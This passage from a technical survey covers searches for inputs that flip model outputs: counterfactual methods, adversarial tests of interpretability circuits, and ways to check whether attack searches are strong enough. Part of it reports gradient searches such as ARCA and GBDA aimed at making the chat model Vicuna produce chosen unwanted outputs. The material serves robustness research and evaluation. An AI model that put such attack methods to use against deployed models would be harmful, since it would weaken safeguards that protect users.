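Changes that cancel each other out cause a different problem. Suppose "old" and "red" each stop "Rome" from flipping the label, but have no effect together. Undoing only one of them loses the flip, while undoing both keeps it. To catch this, the program can run every combination of the changes it was given, which takes 2ᵐ − 2 queries for *m* changes, or 30 for five changes and 1,022 for ten.

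### CLOSS

Searching in order of distance soon becomes infeasible on free text. A 57-word review with 30 possible replacements for each word has about 1.4 million possible two-word changes. Pope and Fern's CLOSS method narrows the search in four steps.

1. Move the word embeddings towards the other label in 30 gradient steps, with a penalty that favours changing few of them. After each step, a language model proposes a likely word for each position, which gives 30 candidates per position.
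2. Keep the 15% of positions that the gradient marks as most influential.
3. Run the classifier on random combinations of candidates. Score each candidate by the average effect of the combinations that contain it, minus the average effect of those that don't.
4. Run a beam search of width 15 that adds one replacement per round, choosing those with the best scores from step 3, and stop at the first flip.

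The score in step 3 estimates a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player adds to a team. Each run counts toward the estimate for every candidate in that combination, so 300 runs test each candidate five times on average, regardless of the text's length.

These scores can correct a misleading first choice. In the earlier two-slot example, setting slot A to 2 was the best first change, but the only failure had A and B both set to 1. With B set to 1, setting A to 1 raises the original score by 0.50, while setting it to 2 raises it by only 0.05. If every combination changes both slots, the estimate is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 for setting A to 1 and −0.45 for setting it to 2, so the right token ranks first. In a template this small, computing the estimates already requires running the failing input. In longer texts, Pope and Fern found pairs of edits that seemed to work only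 together.

The penalty on changed tokens in CLOSS's beam search can't affect the ranking within a round, because all the candidates in a round have the same number of changes. The edits stay small because the search adds one change at a time and stops at the first flip. Removing the last change would therefore undo the flip, but some earlier changes may be unnecessary, so it is still worth trying to undo those.

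The table gives results for RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews of up to 100 words and on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a passage answers a question. Each method could change at most 15% of the tokens. The share of tokens changed covers successful flips only, while the number of queries covers all attempts.

| Method | Reviews: flipped | Tokens changed | Queries | QNLI: flipped | Tokens changed | Queries |
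|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 95.8% | 3.1% | 558 | 94.9% | 3.3% | 455 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 90.6% | 5.7% | not given | 92.7% | 5.1% | not given |
| HotFlip, tuned | 92.9% | 5.1% | 305 | 96.6% | 4.0% | 90 |

CLOSS made the smallest edits, but tuned HotFlip flipped slightly more of the QNLI texts with a fifth of the queries. The Shapley values seem worth computing on reviews, since in tests with BERT a wider beam without them failed more often, even when it used more queries. Nobody enumerated the alternatives, so these figures don't measure how close the edits come to the smallest possible.

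CLOSS would add little on the running template, because the lists already supply the candidates and 760 queries are enough to determine exactly which changes of one or two slots flip the output.

### TIGTEC

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, also replace important words first, but their search can return to an earlier version of the text.

1. Rank the words by importance, using either the classifier's attention weights or SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution to the prediction.
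2. Mask each of the four most important words in turn, and let a BERT model propose 50 replacements for each.
3. Score every new text by the probability of the target label minus 0.3 times its distance in meaning from the original. Keep the best four for each masked word.
4. Accept a text if the target label has a probability of at least 0.65. Put the others in a priority queue, a list that always supplies its best-scoring entry next.
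5. Take the best text from the queue and repeat, until there are three accepted texts or the budget runs out.

Each pass through these steps takes 4 × 50 = 200 classifier runs. If the replacement words came from the running template's lists instead of BERT, a pass would take 4 × 4 = 16 runs. The queue ranks texts by probability and meaning, so the first accepted text may have more changes than necessary. If the queue instead supplied the text with the fewest changes, and each pass tried every slot, TIGTEC would become the exact search in order of distance.

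With a DistilBERT classifier and 1,000 film reviews, TIGTEC flipped 98.2% of the labels and changed 4.2% of the words. CLOSS flipped 97.3% and changed 2.3%, while MiCE flipped 99.6% but changed 18.0%. TIGTEC may have changed more words than CLOSS partly because its threshold of 0.65 is stricter than only requiring the label to flip. On film synopses, where the classifier had to tell horror from comedy, TIGTEC flipped 88.4% of the labels and changed 8.8% of the words.

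How words were chosen for replacement affected the size of the edit more than the success rate. In tuning runs on 20 reviews at a time, choosing words by attention weight succeeded 96.2% of the time on average and changed 4.2% of the words. Choosing them by random importance scores succeeded 92.0% of the time and changed 9.4% of the words.

### Reusing the last near miss

A search can also build on the result of an earlier, similar search. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) look for a set of input features such that, as long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the others can flip the label. Any allowed edit that flips the label must therefore change at least one feature in the set.

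The algorithm goes through the features one at a time, letting each vary together with those it has already proven can vary without flipping the output. If it finds a flip, it adds the new feature to the set of features that stay fixed. Successive searches often differ by a single feature, so the restricted-space search starts from the input that came closest to a flip in the previous search and varies only the new feature.

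On the running template, if five slots are free to vary, freeing a sixth adds 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 assignments. The restricted search would run only four of them, one for each new token in the sixth slot. Any flip it finds is real. If it finds none, one of the other 12,496 assignments could still flip the output, so a full verification has to follow.

De Palma and colleagues tested the method on ReLU image classifiers that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs and objects in small photographs. On a small traffic-sign network, adding the restricted search cut the average time per image from 275 seconds to 55. On their largest network, it cut the time for digits from 9,116 seconds to 5,407 but didn't reduce the time for photographs. They didn't test the method on text, and they warn that it may need substantial changes to handle discrete inputs such as words.

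They call an explanation optimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee, which is again only local minimality. The size of such an explanation can also depend heavily on the order of checking. For another small traffic-sign network, the average explanation had 352 pixels with one order and 737 with another.

### Asking the model for the edit

A language model can propose a counterfactual for its own prediction, which takes one request instead of hundreds. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such proposals on templates small enough to enumerate. In one template, the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 from their age and education, which have 80 × 24 = 1,920 combinations. The other two, on house prices and heart disease, have 1,600 and 1,936 combinations. The researchers ran each model on every combination,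 so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction. Most slots held numbers, so they measured how far each value moved instead of counting changed slots.

When asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave one that flipped their prediction, but only 2.9% of their answers made the smallest possible change. OpenAI's o3 always flipped its prediction, but its changes on heart disease exceeded the smallest one by an average of half the maximum distance. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest value for every slot in 46% of cases.

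When asked for the smallest change, the models made edits that were too small. On the income template, this request lowered the share of edits that flipped the prediction from 97% to 36%. Across all three templates, 14.9% of the answers were exactly right, and no model exceeded 32% on any template. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers while it reasoned raised its flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

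Larger models are better at making edits that flip an output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and sentence pairs. The flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to name the evidence for its prediction and then edit that evidence made the edits smaller but flipped fewer predictions.

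This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding small flips. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar each edit was to the original text, and don't claim that the edits are the smallest possible. Both studies used models released by early 2025, so newer ones may do better. For a small template, it is best to treat the model's proposal as another heuristic result, check it with a query, and then shorten it.

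### When several edits are equally small

Even a provably smallest edit may be one of many. Suppose the model answers "positive" only when the parcel is blue and the city is Paris. With four other colours and four other cities to substitute, eight one-slot edits flip the label. A program that stops at the first might report only the change from "blue" to "red", and a reader could conclude that the city doesn't matter. Finishing the round of 40 queries finds all eight.

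A slot can also affect the label without appearing in any of the smallest edits. In the example with "old", "red" and "Rome", the only smallest edit changes the "Rome" slot, but changing age and colour together can also flip the label.

Bhan and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "this was a great film". Replacing "great" with "dreadful" flips the label, which suggests that the classifier relied on "great". But replacing "this was a" with "absolutely not enough" also flips it, even though "great" remains. Each edit is enough to flip the label in that text, but neither identifies the cause of the original prediction.

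Patterns across many edits are better evidence of what a classifier relies on than any single edit. Pope and Fern noticed that CLOSS often flipped a review by changing one or two sentiment words, while the rest of the review still supported the original label. On QNLI, changing a few words that the question and passage shared was often enough. The classifiers therefore seem to rely heavily on a few sentiment words in the first task and on word overlap in the second.

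The result also depends on which replacements are allowed. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that deleting part of a prompt, masking it or substituting a synonym can lead to different explanations. A template allows only the replacements in its lists, so an edit is smallest only relative to those lists. Adding "Berlin" to the list of cities might reduce the smallest change from two slots to one.

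If the model samples its output at random, the output may flip when the same prompt is run again without any edit. Goethals and colleagues therefore ask how an edit changes the probability that the output has some property, such as a negative tone. Estimating that probability takes repeated runs. With 100 runs of each input, a fall from 60% to 40% is about three standard errors, but the first round on the running template then takes 4,000 queries instead of 40. A few of the 40 estimates may look like flips by chance, so the tester should rerun any apparent flip.

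## A worked case: inputs on which a circuit stops matching its model

Researchers who study a model's internals sometimes claim that a small part of it, called a circuit, performs a particular task. They can test the claim by looking for sentences on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. Running a circuit by itself usually requires a second sentence, so the search is over pairs of sentences, and even a short template has too many pairs to enumerate.

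### What the circuit is supposed to do

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit they described has 26 attention heads (28 in the published version), and three groups of heads perform most of the computation.

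- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
- S-inhibition heads use that signal to turn attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Nothing in this account depends on the store or the drink.

Running the circuit alone requires switching off the rest of the model. Setting the other components' outputs to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average values. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a given position holds a name, but not which name.

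Resample ablation is activation patching, described earlier, applied to everything outside the circuit. The activations come from one patch input *x̃*, such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The program runs the model on the clean input *x* (the sentence under test) and on *x̃*, then runs it on *x* again. In this last run, for every connection outside the circuit, it subtracts the earlier component's contribution on *x* and adds its contribution on *x̃*.

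The subtraction works because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. An experimenter can therefore send a head's clean output to one later head and its patched output to another.

The output of the final run is the circuit's output. Mean ablation gives one output per sentence, while resample ablation gives one per pair.

### The score

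Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compare the two outputs by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token *t* the probability *M*(*t*) and the circuit gives it *C*(*t*), the divergence is

KL = Σ *M*(*t*) ln(*M*(*t*)/*C*(*t*)), summed over the vocabulary.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the circuit reverses them. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. When the model is nearly certain of its answer, the divergence is about −ln p, where p is the probability the circuit gives that answer. A divergence of 5 then means p is about 1 in 150, and a divergence of 10 means p is about 1 in 22,000.

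The circuit has to match the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a 2024 blog post, reports the results of running GPT-2 small on every sentence that the original templates and word lists can produce with the names in one order, about 9 million in all. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 1.348% of them, and it did especially badly on sentences in which Lisa was the giver.

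### Counting the pairs

Take the template "[name1] and [name2] went to the [place]. [name2] gave a [object] to". It has four slots, because the two occurrences of [name2] must hold the same name. A copy of the dataset code in the repository *edge attribution patching* lists eight places and eight objects. The number of names can be inferred from the blog post's total. With 15 templates, only a list of 99 names fits the counts and percentages it gives. The template therefore has

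99 × 98 × 8 × 8 = 620,928 clean inputs.

Each patch input has three separate name slots, and names can repeat (one begins "Joseph and Joseph"). That gives 99³ × 8 × 8 = 62,099,136 patch inputs. In a matched pair, the patch input has the same place and object as the clean input, so each clean input has 99³ = 970,299 possible patch inputs.

| What to run | Number | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
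| Every clean input with one patch input | 620,928 | 10 minutes |
| Every patch input with one clean input | 62,099,136 | 17 hours |
| Every matched pair | 602 billion | 19 years |
| Every pair | 38.6 trillion | 1,200 years |

Enumerating the pairs is out of reach, although either side alone takes less than a day.

### Results from a million pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested circuits for three tasks: IOI, greater-than and docstring. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model is given a Python function and the start of its documentation, and predicts the name of the parameter to be described next.

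For each task, they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 patch inputs and ran the circuit on all one million combinations. They also ran a million matched pairs, in which the patch input differed from the clean one only in the ways used to find the circuits originally. Only parameter names could differ in the docstring task, and only the last two digits of the year could differ in the greater-than task, where the patch input's year always ended in 01.

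| Task | Any patch: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Matched patch: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Matching greatly lowers the averages, but the worst cases become more extreme relative to the rest. The maximum for IOI is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean with any patch and 15.5 with matched patches. A circuit that looks good on average can therefore fail badly on an ordinary sentence.

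Some scores for unmatched pairs, however, don't fit the outputs printed beside them. In the seventh-worst IOI pair, the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first, but the score is 13.50. With a model this confident, that score would mean the circuit gives "Allison" a probability of about 1 in 700,000, but the most probable of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can't have a probability below 1 in 50,257. In one greater-than pair, the model's and the circuit's logits for the top two answers differ by at most 0.02, but the score is 5.13. Either the scores or the printed outputs must contain an error.

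The printed matched pairs show no such conflict, so their scores are safer to rely on. The matched record does have a smaller gap. Its list of the ten worst IOI pairs starts at 7.07, although the reported maximum is 8.83.

### Patterns in the worst pairs

Among the ten worst unmatched IOI pairs, the object in the clean sentence is a kiss four times, a basketball four times and a necklace twice. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when a sentence mentions something romantic. They grouped all the sampled pairs by object and found that the circuit matched the model especially poorly in the high percentiles for "kiss" and "necklace", though it also did badly for some other objects and places. The list has only eight objects, so this is weak evidence about romance in general.

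The genders of the names may also matter, though the paper doesn't discuss this. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name, the giver has a man's name, and the patch input contains only men's names. The list has only six different clean inputs and six different patch inputs, so the pattern could be chance, but a tester could check by changing one name at a time.

The matched failures are easier to interpret. In all ten printed pairs, the circuit's top answer is the giver's name. In the worst pair, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob". The patch input begins "Then, Jacob and Kelly", so it has the giver's name where the clean sentence has the right answer. Three of the ten patch inputs have this feature, whereas random names would produce it about 1% of the time.

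On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs share one patch input, a function with a parameter called `file`. In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", although the clean function has no such parameter. In the worst of them, the right answer is "old". With matched patches, the circuit usually predicts a parameter of the clean function that the sentence has already used.

The greater-than circuit did best, with its top answer agreeing with the model's in all ten of the worst unmatched pairs. The clean inputs in these pairs had late years, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso explain by the number of valid answers. A year ending in 94 allows five and one ending in 01 allows 98, so the patch spreads the probability over many more numbers. If both distributions were uniform, the divergence would be ln(98/5) = 2.98, well below the reported 5.31. The explanation also doesn't account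 for the matched pairs, where the patch year ends in 01 too but the divergence never exceeds 0.60.

### Whether unmatched patches are a fair test

A defender of the IOI circuit could object that unmatched patches test more than the circuit is claimed to do, which is to choose between two names. A patch input with a different place and object also removes information about the store and the drink, which may affect how much probability the model gives to words such as "the" or "her". KL divergence counts those differences even if the circuit picks the right name.

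Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or object, that the removed information isn't needed for the task, and that the patch inputs still follow the same narrow template. These replies justify expecting the circuit to choose the right name under any patch, but not to reproduce the model's probabilities for every other word. A fairer score for unmatched pairs would be the circuit's logit for the wrong name minus its logit for the right one.

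The matched results avoid most of this objection, because the place and object stay the same and the circuit still chooses the wrong name. But they still use one patch input instead of an average. Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit with mean ablation, which can't introduce a particular misleading name such as "Jacob". A failure under resample ablation shows that information from outside the circuit can change the answer, but the same circuit might give the right answer under mean ablation.

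### What a percentile bound covers

The highest score in a random sample may be lower than the highest score in the whole space. To make a claim about the whole space, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive an upper bound on a percentile of the score. To bound the *p*-th percentile *x*ₚ (with *p* as a fraction), they draw *n* independent pairs, sort their scores from low to high, and report the score in position (*p* + ε)*n*, rounded up. The margin ε makes the reported score a little higher than the sample's own *p*-th percentile.

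The bound fails only if at least that many of the scores fall below the true percentile. Each score does so with probability *p*, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

probability that the bound holds = *F*(⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉ − 1; *n*, *p*),

where *F* is the probability of at most that many successes in *n* trials.

A sample of 1,049 independent pairs is enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.005. The reported bound is the sixth-highest score, which is position 1,044 counting from the lowest. About ten scores should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the bound fails only if five or fewer do.

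| Percentile | Margin | Confidence | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

In the first row, the bound is the highest of 59 scores, which is another form of the 3/*N* rule. A larger margin needs fewer pairs but gives a looser bound. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the search space.

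The million unmatched pairs are not independent, because each patch input appears in 1,000 of them. Suppose one patch input in 1,000 breaks the circuit on every clean input. Then 0.1% of all pairs fail, and a million independent pairs would almost certainly include about 1,000 failures. But a sample of 1,000 patch inputs has a 37% chance of containing no bad one, in which case none of the million pairs fails. The shared `file` patch in the docstring results shows that this problem can arise in practice.

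Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 independent ones. That gives 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. A stricter version would use each clean input and each patch input only once to get 1,000 independent pairs.

Crossing the inputs reduces the runs per pair only from three to about one. The program needs 2,000 ordinary runs to collect the outputs and activations, and then a million circuit runs. The same number of runs would cover about 334,000 independent pairs, more than ten times the largest number in the table. Crossing is still useful for finding a single input that makes the circuit stop matching the model when paired with many others.

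A bound on a percentile does not limit the maximum. Even a perfect bound on the 99.99th percentile would leave 0.01% of the 38.6 trillion pairs, or 3.9 billion, above it, and KL divergence has no upper limit. In the matched IOI run of a million pairs, the score rose from 5.34 at the 99.99th percentile to 8.83 at the maximum, all within the highest 100 pairs.

### Newer tests of circuits

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that proves logical statements, to check circuits on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. It compares only the choice among a few candidate tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. Its strongest result is for a model that the researchers built and calibrated for the purpose, not for the original GPT-2-sized model.

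*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits whose output provably stays within a chosen distance of the full model's for every input in a continuous region around given examples. This guarantee covers infinitely many clean inputs, but only one fixed set of patch values for the rest of the network. With other patch values, the circuit's output could still differ from the model's by more than the chosen distance.

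*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on wordings other than those used to find them. One GPT-2 circuit found on two-person IOI sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences. But a circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on those same sentences, at −0.85, so the change of wording can't fully explain the first circuit's −0.62.

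### A proposal for searching from the worst pairs

The adversarial study only sampled pairs, and no published study appears to have run a structured search starting from its worst ones. The local search described earlier would be a natural next step. It can start from any unmatched IOI pair and change one slot in either input.

| Slot | Changes to the clean input | Changes to the patch input |
|---|---|---|
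| First name | 97 | 98 |
| Second name | 97 | 98 |
| Third name | none (repeats the second) | 98 |
| Place | 7 | 7 |
| Object | 7 | 7 |
| *Total* | *208* | *308* |

The clean input allows 97 changes per name instead of 98 because its two names must differ. Each pair therefore has 516 neighbours. Random sampling rarely tests them, since a crossed sample of a million pairs contains on average about 0.3 neighbours of any given pair.

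The search would run as follows.

1. Draw a random sample and keep the worst pair for each of ten different patch inputs. Taking the ten worst pairs overall could mean starting from the same patch input five times, as in the published IOI list.
2. Run the local search from each of these pairs, testing all 516 neighbours in every round.

With ten moves and a final round to confirm the result, one start takes at most 11 × 516 = 5,676 circuit runs, and ten starts take at most 56,760. Each neighbour also contains one new input, which needs an ordinary run to supply its output or activations. That doubles the total to 113,520 runs, or just under two minutes at 1,000 runs a second. The original sample took about nine times as many runs.

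For matched pairs, a change of place or object has to apply to both inputs, so there are 97 + 97 + 3 × 98 + 7 + 7 = 502 neighbours. A more thorough search is also practical, since running all 970,299 matched patch inputs for one clean sentence takes 16 minutes and always finds the worst of them. The tester can then keep the patch names and try all 620,928 clean inputs, changing the place and object on both sides. These two searches can alternate until neither raises the score. The result could still fall short of the overall maximum, because a worse pair might require changing the names in both inputs at once.

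The neighbours also provide controlled comparisons. If changing only "kiss" to "bone" lowers the divergence, the object matters in that pair. Repeating the swap in many random pairs would test the romance hypothesis more directly than looking at the ten worst. The same method would show whether men's names in the patch input, or the giver's name in its first slot, cause the circuit to fail.

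## Judging a search that found nothing

When a search finds a failing input, anyone can confirm the failure with one query. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that when a search finds nothing, either the space contains no failing input or the search is too weak to find one.

Running the same search on more texts doesn't separate these explanations. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) applies the 3/*N* rule to such repetition. If a search finds nothing on 100 independently drawn texts, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at most 3% of all such texts. But this limit applies only to that search, and a stronger one might succeed on all 100.

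A tester can learn more by running the search where the answer is known, either because enumeration has found every failure or because the tester has planted one.

### Checking a search against enumeration

Huang and colleagues ran HotFlip, the gradient-guided search described earlier, on the same test sentences as their exhaustive check and with the same limit on changes. Some of their classifiers had adversarial training, in which HotFlip finds a damaging variant of each training sentence and the classifier learns from both versions. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of breakable sentences on which HotFlip found no failure. (A sentence is breakable if the classifier labels it correctly but gets at least one variant wrong.)

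| Experiment | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive check | Missed by HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 10% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 21% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 42% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 44% |
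| SST, up to 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 38% |
| SST, up to 3 typos | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 92% |

Enumeration lowers the accuracy of the classifier in the last row by 53 points. HotFlip's typos lower it by only four, so the classifier looks robust if HotFlip is the only test.

The gap between the two accuracies grows with the size of the search space, which is smallest for synonyms and largest for typos on SST. A sentence fails the exhaustive check if any variant fails, so adding variants can only lower the exhaustive accuracy, while a heuristic still tests only a small number of them. If each variant independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a sentence with 5,136 variants, the most in the synonym experiment, would have a 5% chance of containing a failure. A sentence with 1,436,026 variants, the most for typos on SST, would almost certainly contain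 a failure. Testing 100 random variants would find a failure about 0.1% of the time for either sentence. HotFlip chooses variants better than random, and real failures are not independent, but a larger space can still make a failure more likely to exist without making the search equally more likely to find it.

Size alone can't explain the miss rates, because the rate for typos on SST was 38% with ordinary training and 92% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier had learned to resist the variants that HotFlip tends to find, and the test used HotFlip again. A tester should therefore avoid judging a model with the same search used to train it.

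Some of the missed failures required only one change. In "you 've seen them a million times .", changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the label from negative to positive. The sentence has 26 variants with one typo, so 26 queries would have found this failure. Replacing "provides" with "gives" in another review had a similar effect. Before trusting a heuristic search that found nothing, a tester should at least run every single-slot change.

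Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, found similar gaps with other kinds of edit. They allowed up to two swaps of neighbouring characters and up to two keyboard typos near the start of AG News articles. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 71.5% under HotFlip and to 60.1% under enumeration. With insertions in place of swaps, accuracy was 79.1% under HotFlip and 59.0% under enumeration, so HotFlip missed 71% of the articles that enumeration broke.

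Zhang and colleagues edited only the first 30 or 35 characters of each article to keep enumeration feasible. They count 20,252,321,116 variants of a 300-character text with up to four deletions and one typo. Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take 234 days.

A weak search can also rank models in the wrong order. The next table compares film review classifiers on inputs with up to one inserted character and one typo.

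| Training | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| Random edits added | 57.0% | 33.8% |
| HotFlip edits added | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| A3T with HotFlip | 66.3% | 44.7% |
| A3T with enumeration | 65.0% | 55.2% |

HotFlip ranks the last three classifiers in the reverse of their true order. Someone choosing a model by its accuracy under HotFlip would pick the one trained on HotFlip edits, which is slightly less accurate under enumeration than the one trained on random edits.

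A3T, the method in the last two rows, combines search with interval bounds. During training, it searches over edits such as insertions and deletions, using either HotFlip or enumeration. It then uses bounds to cover all the allowed substitutions at once for each text that the search returns. With HotFlip, the resulting loss may be above or below the true worst case, because the search can miss the worst insertion while the bounds overestimate the effect of the substitutions.

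The same division could give a tester a guarantee. On the running template, the tester would enumerate the 3,125 fillings of five slots and, for each one, compute a bound over the other five slots. If all 3,125 bounds exclude a failure, no assignment fails. This guarantee doesn't hold if a heuristic chooses only some of the fillings. The method also needs bounds tight enough to exclude failures, and these are difficult to obtain for transformers.

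### Planting a solution

When the space is too large to enumerate, a tester can create a problem with a known solution and see whether the search finds it. The solution has to come from the model's own behaviour. If the tester instead labels a random assignment of the running template a failure, the scores of the other assignments can't be used to locate it, and even an excellent search will need millions of queries.

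Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for image classifiers.

1. Make many altered copies of an image, some with changes well below the allowed size and others exactly at the limit.
2. Run the copies through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the slightly altered copies, and another to the copies at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
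4. Run the original attack on the new network. Every copy at the limit is a valid solution, so the attack should find one.
5. Run a random search with about as many queries as the attack used.

The last step shows how hard the test is. If the random search also succeeds most of the time, passing means little.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether 13 published evaluations of defences could find planted failures, and 11 could not. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They stress that failing the test makes an evaluation unreliable but doesn't prove the model is vulnerable. Passing doesn't prove the search was good either, since real failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

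A tester with the model's weights could adapt this to a template by training a new last layer that separates one chosen assignment from several hundred others. Some of the remaining assignments would probably get the new label too, so the tester should run a random sample to check that solutions are rare.

ARCA and GBDA, two of the gradient-guided searches described earlier, had made the chat model Vicuna produce a chosen unwanted output in at most 8% of attempts. To find out whether weak searching explained this low rate, Carlini and colleagues built text tests with harmless targets on GPT-2, using brute force to ensure that each had a known solution.

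1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put different sequences of a fixed number of tokens before it and record the next token that GPT-2 produces. Try every sequence if possible, or a million random ones.
3. Keep the piece of text if the next token is nearly always the same but occasionally differs. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but "The first name [Barack" would probably produce a closing bracket.
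4. Make the rarest of these next tokens the target.
5. Run the search on the same space. It passes if it finds any sequence that produces the target.

Eight sets of tests used 2 to 20 free tokens and targets that appeared about once in a million sequences. The searches could also use more tokens than the known solution had, which enlarges the search space but allows more solutions.

| Tokens the search may use | Tests passed by ARCA | Tests passed by GBDA |
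|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Both searches failed most tests even with ten times as many tokens, so their failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. But the comparison didn't include a random search with the same budget. Random sampling finds a one-in-a-million target 63% of the time in a million draws, but only 1% of the time in 10,000, so whether ARCA's 11.1% success rate is better than random depends on how many queries it used. The difficulty of each test is also uncertain, because a target that appeared once in a million draws could plausibly have a true frequency anywhere from 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000.

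These figures come from searches available in 2023 and a model from 2019, and Carlini and colleagues expected stronger searches to follow. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on newer searches. They fed a model a random input of one to ten tokens, recorded the output logits, and searched for the input that had produced them. Their method, SODA, is a relaxation that periodically restarts from random weights. On TinyStories-33M, a very small model, it recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, about four times as many as the next-best method. The comparison included GCG and ARCA, with similar limits on computing time.

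Only the original input counts as a solution in this test, whereas any sequence that produces the target passes the GPT-2 tests. But a full set of logits guides the search much more than a label does. With inputs of up to three tokens and one output token, SODA recovered 99.9% of inputs from the full logits but 0.7% from the output token alone. Much of that drop is unavoidable, because many inputs produce the same next token. Still, a planted test should give the search the same feedback as the real task, or it may make the search look better than it is.

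Another advantage of recovering a known input is that failure is detectable. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the mismatch with the recorded activations stays around 10⁻¹¹ as long as every recovered token is right, and jumps at the first wrong one. A search for an adversarial input has no known best value to compare with, so a highest score of 0.4 may be the true maximum or only a local optimum.

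The GPT-2 design also works on the 20-slot template. Running a small model on a million random assignments takes about 17 minutes. The tester can then pick a next token that appeared only once and check whether the heuristic finds an assignment that produces it within 10,000 queries, which random search would do about 1% of the time. This test can't measure how well the search finds targets too rare to appear in the sample.

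### Comparing two searches fairly

One search may succeed more often than another only because its search space is less restricted. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, the improved version of a genetic attack could replace the same word more than once, which is a change to the algorithm, but it also chose from 50 candidate words at each step instead of 8. The difference in success between the two versions therefore doesn't show how much the new algorithm helped.

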